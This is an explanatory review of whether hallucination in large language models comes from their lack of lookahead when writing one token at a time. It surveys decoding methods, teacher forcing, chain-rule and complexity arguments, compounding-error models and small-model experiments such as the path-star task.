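# Hallucination in language models and the lack of lookahead: the causal claim, the evidence and the remedies

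## How language models write, and what looking ahead would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models write fluent prose and working code, but they sometimes state falsehoods just as fluently, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Newer models still hallucinate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models with requests for code that was impossible or relied on things that do not exist, and confident fabrication was every model's most common behaviour.

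One explanation for hallucination is that language models do not look ahead. A model writes text one small piece at a time and does not take pieces back, so it can begin a sentence that has no true ending and then invent a false one. Whether this explanation is right depends largely on what "looking ahead" means.

### From tokens to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score for every token based on all the text so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports some of these probabilities for a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and each of these can begin a correct answer. "Mos", which can begin "Moscow", had a probability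 of 0.312.

A decoding method selects a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which here is "Mos", even though the beginnings of the right answer together hold about half the probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about a quarter of runs would open with "Saint". A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) recounts that Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling after finding that greedy decoding can produce repetitive or incoherent text. However, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models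 with Attention* (2026) describes how sampling one improbable token that fits its surroundings can lead a text away from the facts, with no strong force to bring it back.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends them all and drops the least probable. It can therefore choose a text whose first token wasn't the most probable, if the next few tokens make that text more probable than the others. But beam search ranks texts by probability, and a false text can be more probable than a true one.

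Whatever the rule, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model emits a special end token. This is autoregressive generation, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Other designs exist, but Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe this one as the dominant approach.

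### Two things called next-token prediction

The phrase "next-token prediction" can refer to two procedures, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that critics of language models often conflate them. One is the loop above, in which the model reads its own output. The other is a training method called teacher forcing. At every position in an existing text, developers give the model the correct text up to that point and adjust the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In the notation of *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), training maximises the sum of $\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the true text before position $t$. During generation, the model's own earlier tokens replace the true ones.

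In this kind of training, the next prediction starts from the correct token whatever the model would have chosen, so a model inclined to write "Mos" gets no practice at continuing from "Mos". According to *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), models trained with teacher forcing never learn to handle errors that build up during generation. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and developers reward the good ones, does expose a model to its own mistakes.

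A model that has learned good next-token probabilities can still make occasional errors while writing. These errors add up over a long text (compounding error), though a program wrapped around the model could check the output, back up and try again. But if teacher forcing failed to teach good probabilities, Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, no such program can recover a plan that the model never learned.

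### What counts as a hallucination

In this dispute, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported and presented as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it had the narrower meaning of output unrelated to the source sentence. In research on summaries, even a true sentence counted if the source document did not support it. In one of the paper's examples, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true of the world but unfaithful to the passage. The argument about lookahead mostly concerns false statements about the world, though some of its best-known test questions supply all the facts in the prompt.

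An error of reasoning differs from a hallucination in that the model has the facts right but draws a bad conclusion or makes a bad choice from them. In chess, a weak move on a correctly described board is an error of planning, while a claim that White can take the queen when a pawn stands in the way is a hallucination. The two can overlap, as when a model makes a mistake in a calculation and reports the result as fact. Liu and colleagues also exclude confident guessing that training has encouraged, which Kalai and colleagues treat as central to the problem. It seems better to count these guesses as hallucinations, because an invented date misleads a reader however it arose.

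A false statement can be a hallucination even when the work around it is sound. Of the hallucinations that *Refusing the Impossible* catalogued, 43% came with code that used only real packages and ran without trouble. The falsehood was in a comment, a function name or the accompanying explanation.

### Commitment

For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and studied at the University of Pennsylvania. No such senator exists, but GPT-4 answered "Yes" and added, "His name was John P. Hale". Hale did represent New Hampshire, but he went to Bowdoin College, and GPT-4 gave Bowdoin when the researchers asked about his education separately. They called this pattern snowballing. Once GPT-4 had written "Yes" and "His name was", it could continue coherently only with a name, and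 any name would have been wrong.

A model makes a commitment when it emits a token that restricts which answers can coherently follow, as "Yes" did here. The decoding loop doesn't prevent the model from writing "Yes, or rather no", so a commitment makes some continuations unlikely but not impossible.

Every token a language model writes is final, and in that sense *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) is right that next-token prediction forces a model to commit at every step. But some tokens commit it to very little. When Yeom and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty along its answers, they found almost none at most tokens and sharp peaks at a few, such as the one where the name of the answer begins. In the senator example, "was" adds almost nothing to what "Yes" had already settled.

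### Three senses of lookahead

Lookahead means that possible later tokens influence the choice of the current one. This influence can occur in the probabilities, inside the network, or through an explicit search, and a model may have one form without the others.

Take the probabilities first. Suppose a model gives the complete reply "No" a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 over forty replies of the form "Yes, his name was" plus a name. Its probability of opening with "Yes" is then 0.4, the total over everything that could follow. The future is already in the number. Blondel and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show an exact correspondence between models that score whole texts and models that score one token at a time, in which the score $q$ of a token $y$ after the text $s$ is

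$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y)$$

Here $r$ is the token's own immediate reward and $V$ summarizes the value of all possible continuations after $y$ is added to the text. (The end token has no $V$, because nothing follows it.) A model that writes left to right can therefore, in principle, take every continuation into account without writing any of them out. This result concerns what such scores can express, and a trained network may fall well short of it. The result also doesn't show that the output will be true. If people in the training text often answer "Yes, his name was", then "Yes" should get a high probability as a prediction of text, and perfect lookahead of this kind will reproduce the habit.

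Lookahead inside the network means that the model represents a later word before writing it. In the standard example, a model that will write "accountant" next must first write "an" rather than "a". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found internal features in some Qwen-3 models that represent "accountant" and cause the model to write "an". They call this latent planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) stresses that it cannot be seen by studying only the output. Information about later words can also be present without serving as a plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish "pre-caching", where the network computes something because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where what helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too.

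In the most literal sense, looking ahead means explicit search, in which a program tries several continuations before it chooses a token. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) describes a simple procedure that extends each of the K most probable next tokens by a fixed number of greedy steps, then scores each candidate by adding up the log-probabilities along the way, with distant tokens counting for less. Noci and colleagues show why looking ahead can matter with a 4×4 Sudoku. The row and column of the first blank cell allow either 1 or 3. A later blank allows only 3, so the first must be 1, but a player who fills the cells in order without looking further has to guess. Their method looks ahead through extra hidden steps before each chosen token, without writing out trial text, so it falls somewhere between search and internal representation.

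Search can improve a model's results for reasons other than lookahead. The models in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) examined possible continuations before choosing a token, and they outperformed ordinary models that had more parameters. On some tasks, however, the benefit may have come from the additional computation rather than from the content of the continuations. The same doubt applies to any remedy that adds computation.

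Much of the dispute about hallucination comes from mixing these senses. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) calls hallucination "the structural consequence of this forward-only architecture, not a training artifact", because nothing in the loop revises a token in light of later ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that hallucinations come from badly chosen openings, such as "Adam Kalai was born on". It argues that writing word by word is statistically no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. The first argument is about missing search and revision, while the second is about probabilities and expressly ignores the limits of computation. Both could be correct, since a good next-token distribution may exist that a real network cannot compute in a single pass. Neither paper establishes how many hallucinations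 come from a lack of lookahead.

### The causal claim

Stated exactly, the explanation has four premises:

1. Emitted tokens stay in the context and influence everything written after them.
2. The model picks a token without establishing that the resulting text can be truthfully completed.
3. Once committed, the model favours consistency with what it has written over correction.
4. It therefore invents what the opening requires.

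We know from how the decoding loop works that emitted tokens stay, but finding out how much this matters takes experiments. These can change the design, using models that revise earlier positions or searches that abandon a bad opening. Permanence alone cannot produce a hallucination, because a model that has written "Yes" can still retract it.

It is harder to establish whether a model picks tokens without regard to a truthful completion. Mathematical arguments show what next-token probabilities can contain, experiments with small models show what models learn from teacher forcing in practice, and studies of internal states show whether a network represents the ending before it writes the opening. Yeom and colleagues found that in nine models tuned to follow instructions, between 16% and 47% of the wrong answers came when possible first tokens of the right answer held at least 0.2 of the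 probability. In about four-fifths of those cases, the model started with such a token and went wrong afterwards, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" and the answer was Adam Smith. The opening did not force that error, because "Adam" had a truthful completion. But a high probability on "Adam" does not show that the model favoured Smith, since both names begin with it.

Researchers can test for a preference for consistency in two ways. They can compare what a model writes after its own mistake with what it answers in a fresh conversation, or they can intervene in the network partway through a reply. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, intervened in a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, after running it 20 times on each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts the model produced at least two right and two wrong replies, and the right and wrong replies nearly always diverged at the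 first generated token. Copying internal activations from a wrong run into a right one made the answer wrong in 68.5% of trials, averaged over the network's layers, while the reverse copy corrected it in only 16.0%. Errors therefore seemed easier to cause than to correct, but this may owe as much to the model's low chance of answering correctly as to any pull towards consistency, since rerunning the prompts without intervening gave a right answer only 10.4% of the time.

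Testing whether a lack of lookahead causes hallucinations requires checking whether they become rarer when a model can reason, search or revise before committing to an answer. It also matters how many hallucinations occur when nothing the model has already written commits it to an answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nothing it had already written obliged it to give a date, so lookahead could have helped only by steering the first token towards a refusal.

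## Mathematical arguments about writing left to right

Two short mathematical arguments dominate the dispute over next-token prediction. The first is that a model writing left to right can reproduce any way of writing, including one that plans every sentence in advance. The second is that such a model must fail on long texts because small errors accumulate. The algebra is right in both, so the dispute is about whether their assumptions hold for real models.

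### What the chain rule guarantees

The defence of next-token prediction starts from the chain rule of probability, which also gives the product formula for the probability of a whole text. Take any source of texts, for example a novelist who plots the last chapter before writing the first. Each possible novel has some probability of coming from this source. To find the probability of an opening, add up the probabilities of all the novels that begin with it. Then divide the total for the opening with one more token by the total for the opening without it. The result is the exact probability of that token:

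$$\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\frac{p(y_1,\dots,y_t)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

Multiplying these fractions along a whole novel cancels each numerator with the next denominator and leaves only the probability of the novel. Sampling one token at a time from the exact fractions therefore produces the same novels, equally often, as the novelist would. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, since it applies to any distribution. The fractions still reflect the novelist's planning, because an opening that suits none of the planned endings begins no novel and so has a total probability of zero.

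The exact probability of a token thus sums over every possible future, but it counts false futures as well as true ones. What matters for hallucination is an opening's completion value, the probability that a text begun in this way will end up true or correct. For an opening $s$,

$$C(s)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid s)\,T(s\oplus y)$$

where $y$ runs over all the ways of finishing the text, and $T$ is 1 if the finished text is true and 0 if it is false. The completion value depends on the writer as well as on the opening. "Adam" can lead to the right answer when that answer is Adam Smith, but its completion value is near zero in a model that nearly always goes on to write "Levine".

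Suppose someone asks a model who wrote an obscure pamphlet, and it has two possible openings. Opening A, "The author was", has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely names, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. Opening B, "I don't know", has a probability of 0.4 and can only be followed by a full stop. Greedy decoding takes A, the more probable opening, and ends with an answer that has a probability of 0.06. It misses the most likely complete answer, B, even though every next-token probability was exact. A beam search that kept both openings would find B, and sampling would produce it in 40% of runs.

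If one of the ten names is right, A has a completion value of 0.1. B has a completion value of 1 if we count an honest admission of ignorance as correct. Suppose instead that the ten endings of A are ten wordings of the same true answer, and B is a popular myth that people always word in the same way. A then has a completion value of 1 and B of 0, so greedy decoding gives a true answer while a search for the likeliest text gives a false one. Such a search may also be impractical. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that finding the most probable complete text can be hard even when each next-token probability is quick to compute.

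For the probabilities to look ahead to truth, they would have to weight each token $a$ by its completion value:

$$\pi_{\text{true}}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{C(s\oplus a)}{C(s)}$$

In the first version of the pamphlet example, this lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.13 and raises that of B to 0.87. Developers can aim for something like this by rewarding a model's whole answers while penalising drift from its original behaviour. Blondel and colleagues point out that the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reward rules out false answers completely and treats all true ones alike, this gives the formula above.

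Ordinary training has no such reward, but Blondel and colleagues show that it still favours statistical lookahead. They compared a model that scores single tokens with one that scores whole texts, and proved that both reach the same minimum loss on the same data. Teacher forcing that reaches this minimum therefore yields next-token scores that include the value of every continuation. They checked this with vocabularies and texts small enough to sum over every possible text, and both models reached the same loss along nearly the same curve.

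Blondel and colleagues infer that when teacher forcing fails to teach planning, the cause is the difficulty of minimizing the objective rather than the objective itself. Small models trained on lookahead tasks show that this difficulty can be serious. The proof also treats the model as a table with a separate entry for every possible context, whereas a real network has to compute the entries. Blondel and colleagues concede that the network must therefore score the next token and estimate the value of everything that could follow at the same time, using only the preceding tokens.

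### The cost of an exact probability

No program can, in practice, sum over every possible continuation of a text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text will end in the word "love", which requires a sum over all the texts that end that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts. A completion value is the same kind of sum, taken over texts that are true instead of texts that end in "love". Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares two ways of turning scores into probabilities. An autoregressive model computes one sum over the vocabulary for each token, while a model that scores whole texts has to compute a single sum over all possible texts.

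A program that writes one token at a time, with little computation for each, may not produce texts with the right probabilities. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, using texts that consist of a large number followed by its prime factors. A program that may write in any order can produce these easily by picking some primes, multiplying them and putting the product in front. A program that writes left to right and remembers only its own output has to write the number first and then factor it, and no one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to do that.

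This is a small example of the causal claim about hallucination. The opening is easy to write, but it commits the program to an ending that it cannot find, and any plausible-looking primes it writes instead will almost certainly be wrong. A standard language model has the same limitation because its internal activations depend only on the text so far, so it cannot choose the factors at random, store them privately and then write the product. Arnon and colleagues also prove that a small private memory would not help much, because a program without one can imitate $k$ bits of memory if it is roughly $2^k$ times larger.

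Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, had earlier proved a similar result with logic puzzles. Each text is a formula followed by a solution, such as "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)" followed by 1101, which makes A1, A2 and A4 true and A3 false. Checking that a solution fits is quick. But right after the formula, the model must compute the probability that the next symbol is 1, which is above zero exactly when some solution makes A1 true. Lin and colleagues show how to rewrite any formula so that this probability is above zero exactly when the original formula has a solution. A model with the right next-token probabilities could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient program can.

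More training does not remove this limit. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the model's parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text to overcome it. The limit also applies to approximations, since no efficient model can keep all its next-token probabilities within any fixed factor of the true ones.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows a limit that holds if P is not equal to NP (the usual assumption that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find). For some efficient language model and some efficient check, no efficient next-token model can write exactly those of the original model's texts that pass the check. If the check is for truth, the model ruled out is the one that weights each token by its completion value. A developer can still let the original model finish its texts and discard those that fail.

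All of these are worst-case results. They prove that some hard distributions exist, but they don't show that everyday questions are among them. If a model never learned a stranger's birthday, no amount of computation will produce the date. A writer also doesn't need exact completion values. With a reliable check for truth, a program could write a hundred continuations of each opening and count the true ones, which would usually give the completion value to within ten percentage points. This method fails when true endings are very rare, as with the prime factors, or when no such check exists.

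Lin and colleagues found that a model can escape their limit if it writes hidden text before the visible text. Hidden text after the visible text adds no power.

### How much one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute the probabilities for the next token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a pass, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can compute only what a simple kind of circuit can. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers that answer immediately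 tend to place them in TC⁰.

A transformer is shallow because it processes all its input tokens in parallel, which also lets developers train it quickly on huge amounts of text. But this shallowness makes it bad at long chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For instance, under standard conjectures, one pass cannot solve systems of linear equations of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result concerns exact solutions for large enough inputs. A big network may handle small cases easily, so we can't use the theorem to predict the length at which a given chatbot will fail.

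The theorem supports one premise of the causal claim, that a model picks a token without establishing that the text can be completed truthfully. If a model has to begin with "Yes" or "No", and finding the right word takes a long enough chain of dependent steps, the model cannot work through them in a single pass, so training can only teach it to guess well.

Every extra token gives the model another pass, which can use the results of earlier passes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length $n$:

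| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most those solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can solve |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Such a machine can track a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone keeps swapping the cups. A transformer can track the ball by writing down its position after each swap, which takes about one token per swap.

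More tokens continue to help beyond that. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that if a transformer may write about $r$ tokens, where $r$ is at least the length of the input, then raising the allowance to $r^{1+\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. Earlier results showed that transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other, but those results alone prove such a gain only when the allowance rises from $r$ to $r^9$. The paper reduces the exponent from 9 to $1+\varepsilon$ by padding the inputs with blank symbols.

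These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and their constructions use an idealised transformer. Even with a chain of thought, a model that writes a polynomial number of tokens can do only polynomial-time computation, so it cannot solve Lin and colleagues' logic puzzles in general if P is not equal to NP.

### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known argument that autoregressive models can't write long correct texts. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing can bring it back. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

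$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no error, and one of 200 tokens about 13%. A better model only slows this decline. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of an error-free answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun concludes that the field needs a different kind of model.

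Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors are unrecoverable. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version also assumes that there is a single right answer, which the model must match token by token. This is reasonable for a password or a sum, but a question about rivers has millions of acceptable answers, so a token that departs from one of them often leads to another.

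Independence matters less than it seems to. The chance of an error-free text is always a product

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

where $e_t$ is the chance of an error at token $t$ when all the earlier tokens were right. The decline is exponential if these chances stay above some fixed level. If they shrink as the text goes on, because the context makes the next token easier to predict, the decline is slower. With $e_t=0.5/t$, for example, a text has to become four times as long before its chance of being error-free halves. Only measurement can settle which case applies to a given model and task.

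Dependence between errors does matter when researchers estimate $e$ by counting wrong tokens. If 200-token replies contain two wrong tokens on average and the errors are independent, about 13% of the replies have no errors. If the wrong tokens instead come in bunches of ten, with at most one bunch per reply, 80% have no errors. Snowballing produces such bunches, so the more a model's errors lead to further errors, the more the formula underestimates the share of error-free replies, although the replies with errors contain more of them.

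Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant rate. They argue that the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, then

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite measurements in which roughly 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. This fits Yeom and colleagues' finding that uncertainty peaks sharply at a few tokens in a model's answers.

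However, concentrating errors in a few key tokens does little by itself to change the chance of a correct answer. If an answer of 200 tokens has ten key tokens with an error rate of 5% each and 190 others with a rate of 0.01%, its chance of being correct is about 59%. If we spread the same expected number of errors evenly over all 200 tokens, the chance is still about 59%. The long-run decline changes only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of the length, the chance of success falls as a power of the length. If $k$ stops growing, the chance stops falling, provided that errors on the other tokens become negligible.

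Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis. They call their framework a synthesis and acknowledge that no one has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. Their own evidence may even contradict the hypothesis, because a stable share of about 9% would mean that $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the decline would still be exponential, though slower.

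Compounding errors are a poor explanation for short falsehoods. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each answer was only a few tokens long, so small errors had almost no room to accumulate. The argument applies better to long derivations, programs and reports.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between teacher forcing and generation. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* credits the term to Ranzato and colleagues (2016). The mismatch may raise a model's error rate once it has made a mistake, and experiments on self-conditioning have looked for such a rise. Exposure bias affects how much goes wrong after the first error, but not the chance of a flawless text, which depends only on what happens before that error.

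Researchers met the same problem earlier in imitation learning, where a machine learns by copying an expert. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the analysis to Kääriäinen (2006) and Ross and Bagnell (2010). A program trained on a skilled driver's trips has no examples of driving at the edge of the road, so it doesn't learn how to steer back. Suppose the program has a probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving the expert's path at each of $T$ steps and never returns. Every step after the first error is then bad too, so the expected number of bad steps is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ when $\varepsilon T$ is small, and doubling $T$ nearly quadruples it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and 200 steps, about 19 steps go wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if each error affected only its own step.

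This might suggest that training on correct text is hopeless, but the mathematics also contains some reassurance. Let $P$ be the true distribution of texts and $Q$ the model's. A standard measure of the gap between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, obeys a chain rule of its own, which Arnon and colleagues use in their proofs:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\Vert\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

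The prefixes $y_{<t}$ on the right come from the true distribution, as in teacher forcing. A model that predicts well after correct prefixes will therefore generate whole texts with nearly the right frequencies, even if it was never trained on its own mistakes. If the gap averages 0.001 per token in natural-log units, it adds up to 0.2 over 200 tokens. A standard inequality then implies that the model's probability of writing any given kind of text, including text with a false statement, differs from the true probability by at most 32 percentage points. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 100 points and is useless. Blondel and colleagues derive a similar bound, which also grows in proportion to the length.

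The two results are compatible. As a text gets longer, the model is more likely to have left the path, and a departure can spoil more tokens. The reassuring result requires a model that can get very close to the true probabilities. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies models that cannot represent the true distribution. It proves that next-token training can then produce a model that is worse than the best of its kind by a factor that grows with the length of the text, and that no next-token training objective avoids this. The limits on a single pass are a reason to expect that real transformers sometimes cannot represent the true distribution either.

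Training on a model's own output should reduce exposure bias. Jelassi and colleagues trained a model on its own continuations to make their statistics match those of real ones. It became as accurate as a model trained by reinforcement learning with a checker. This is consistent with exposure bias reducing accuracy, but such training changes other things too, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to recover from its own mistakes.

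### Recovery and checking

LeCun's assumption that errors are unrecoverable is the easiest to test, because anyone can watch a model write a wrong intermediate result and then correct it. Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. If a model goes off track with probability 1% at each step and returns with probability 10%, it is on track about 91% of the time in the long run, and this figure does not fall as the text gets longer.

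A high chance of being on track at the end matters more for a calculation, where only the last line counts, than for a biography. If a biography's third sentence gives a false birthplace and the rest is accurate, the text has recovered in Miranda's sense, but the false birthplace stands unless the model retracts it. Models probably learn little about retraction from published prose, since most writers remove their mistakes before anyone else reads the text.

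Recovery is far more reliable when a program outside the model checks the work. Suppose a derivation has 2,000 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each. If the model can only rewrite the whole derivation until one attempt contains no error, it will need more than 500 million attempts on average. If a checker tests every step and the model immediately replaces the bad ones, it will need about 2,020 attempts at single steps.

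However, checking each step cannot replace lookahead. A chess program can confirm that a move is legal without calculating whether it loses the game. Similarly, a step in a mathematical argument may follow from the previous lines and still not lead to a solution. To avoid getting stuck, a system needs either an estimate of the completion value or the ability to back up and try another route.

Formal proofs are the most demanding test of the strict formula. A computer checks every line, and one wrong token usually makes the whole proof fail. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, the formula implies that a 10,000-token proof has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. Yet in 2026 AI systems wrote long proofs that passed computer checkers. Either their error rates were far lower than 0.1%, or they recovered from their errors. A finished proof does not show which, because a system may draft,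 check and discard many attempts before producing it.

The proofs therefore show that the strict formula does not describe a model working with a checker. Miranda writes that the argument can be sound algebra and still be false "as a model of the system we actually run". The proofs are weaker evidence about a model that writes a single draft with no outside help, which is how many people get answers from a chatbot. They also have little bearing on factual hallucinations, because no proof checker can reject a false statement about where a senator went to college.

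## Small models trained on tasks that need lookahead

Exact next-token probabilities reflect every possible ending, but training may not produce them. Researchers test this by training models on artificial tasks in which the right first token depends on something much later in the answer. Because they generate the data themselves, they know how far ahead a model has to look and can test it on problems it has never seen.

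Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the best-known of these tasks, the path-star task, as a minimal test of lookahead. Their models did no better on it than random guessing. This further supports the premise that a model commits to a beginning before it has found a correct ending. In later experiments, the failure depended heavily on the details of the training data.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph consists of numbered points, or nodes. Several branches of equal length leave a central node and never meet again. The model reads a list of the connections between nodes (the edges) in random order, followed by the numbers of the central node and the goal, which is the node at the end of one branch. It must then write the path from the centre to the goal, one node at a time.

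Take a graph with three branches, where the centre is 7 and the goal is 6. The model reads these edges:

1→6, 7→3, 5→0, 9→4, 7→8, 2→5, 3→9, 8→1, 7→2

Three edges leave 7, so the next node could be 3, 8 or 2, and the edges themselves don't show which is right. The easiest solution is to work backwards from the goal, 6. The only edge into 6 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 8, which is next to the centre, so the path starts 7, 8. The rest needs no lookahead, because only one edge leaves 8 and only one leaves 1. The answer is 7, 8, 1, 6. An answer that opens with 7, 3 has a completion value of zero, since no edge connects that branch to the goal. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a model writing left to right has to trace the whole branch back to the centre before it can produce the 8.

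Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs, with node numbers drawn at random from 100 values. Within an experiment, all training and test graphs had the same number of branches and the same branch length, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. The models were a small transformer, a larger one already trained on ordinary text (OpenAI's GPT-2 large), and Mamba, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer.

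Nearly all the models learned to reproduce their training paths perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ branches they wrote the correct path only about $1/d$ of the time, as if they had picked a branch at random. Accuracy was 48.5% to 49.8% with two branches, 19.1% to 20.2% with five, and 8.1% to 10.3% with ten. With twenty branches, the two models trained from scratch could not fit the training data.

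### How the first step loses its supervision

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure in two stages. In the first, teacher forcing puts the correct path up to 8 in the model's input when it learns to predict the next node. The model only has to find the edge that starts with 8 and copy the other end. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre, and more data doesn't remove it.

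To check that the models had learned it, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. The models followed that branch to its end at least 95.9% of the time on all the graphs they had fit. In the example above, a model given 7, 3 would continue with 9, 4, even though the goal was 6.

In the second stage, the model has little left to learn from the later nodes, because it already predicts them almost perfectly. Only the first node still provides a training signal for working backwards, and that signal is weak, because the model has to chain several lookups within a single pass and gets no credit for a chain that is partly right. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only the right one would beat guessing. The paper presents this as an informal argument and lists exceptions. In a path-star graph, for instance,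 every backward step is the same operation, so a model already biased towards repeating one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

The first node is hard to predict even when there is nothing to copy. When the researchers trained GPT-2 large to write only that node, it still scored 50.2% with two branches and 10.4% with ten. The shortcut therefore does its harm at the later nodes, because the model learns to predict them by copying when they could have taught it the intermediate steps.

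### Reversed and teacherless training

If this explanation is right, the task should become learnable when the first token needs no lookahead, or when the model can't see the earlier nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested both predictions. In reversed training, the model wrote the path from the goal back to the centre, so the example's answer became 6, 1, 8, 7. In teacherless training, they replaced the revealed part of the path with copies of a meaningless token, and the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 large gave these results, as percentages of test paths written correctly:

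| Branches | Nodes per path, with the centre | Standard | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
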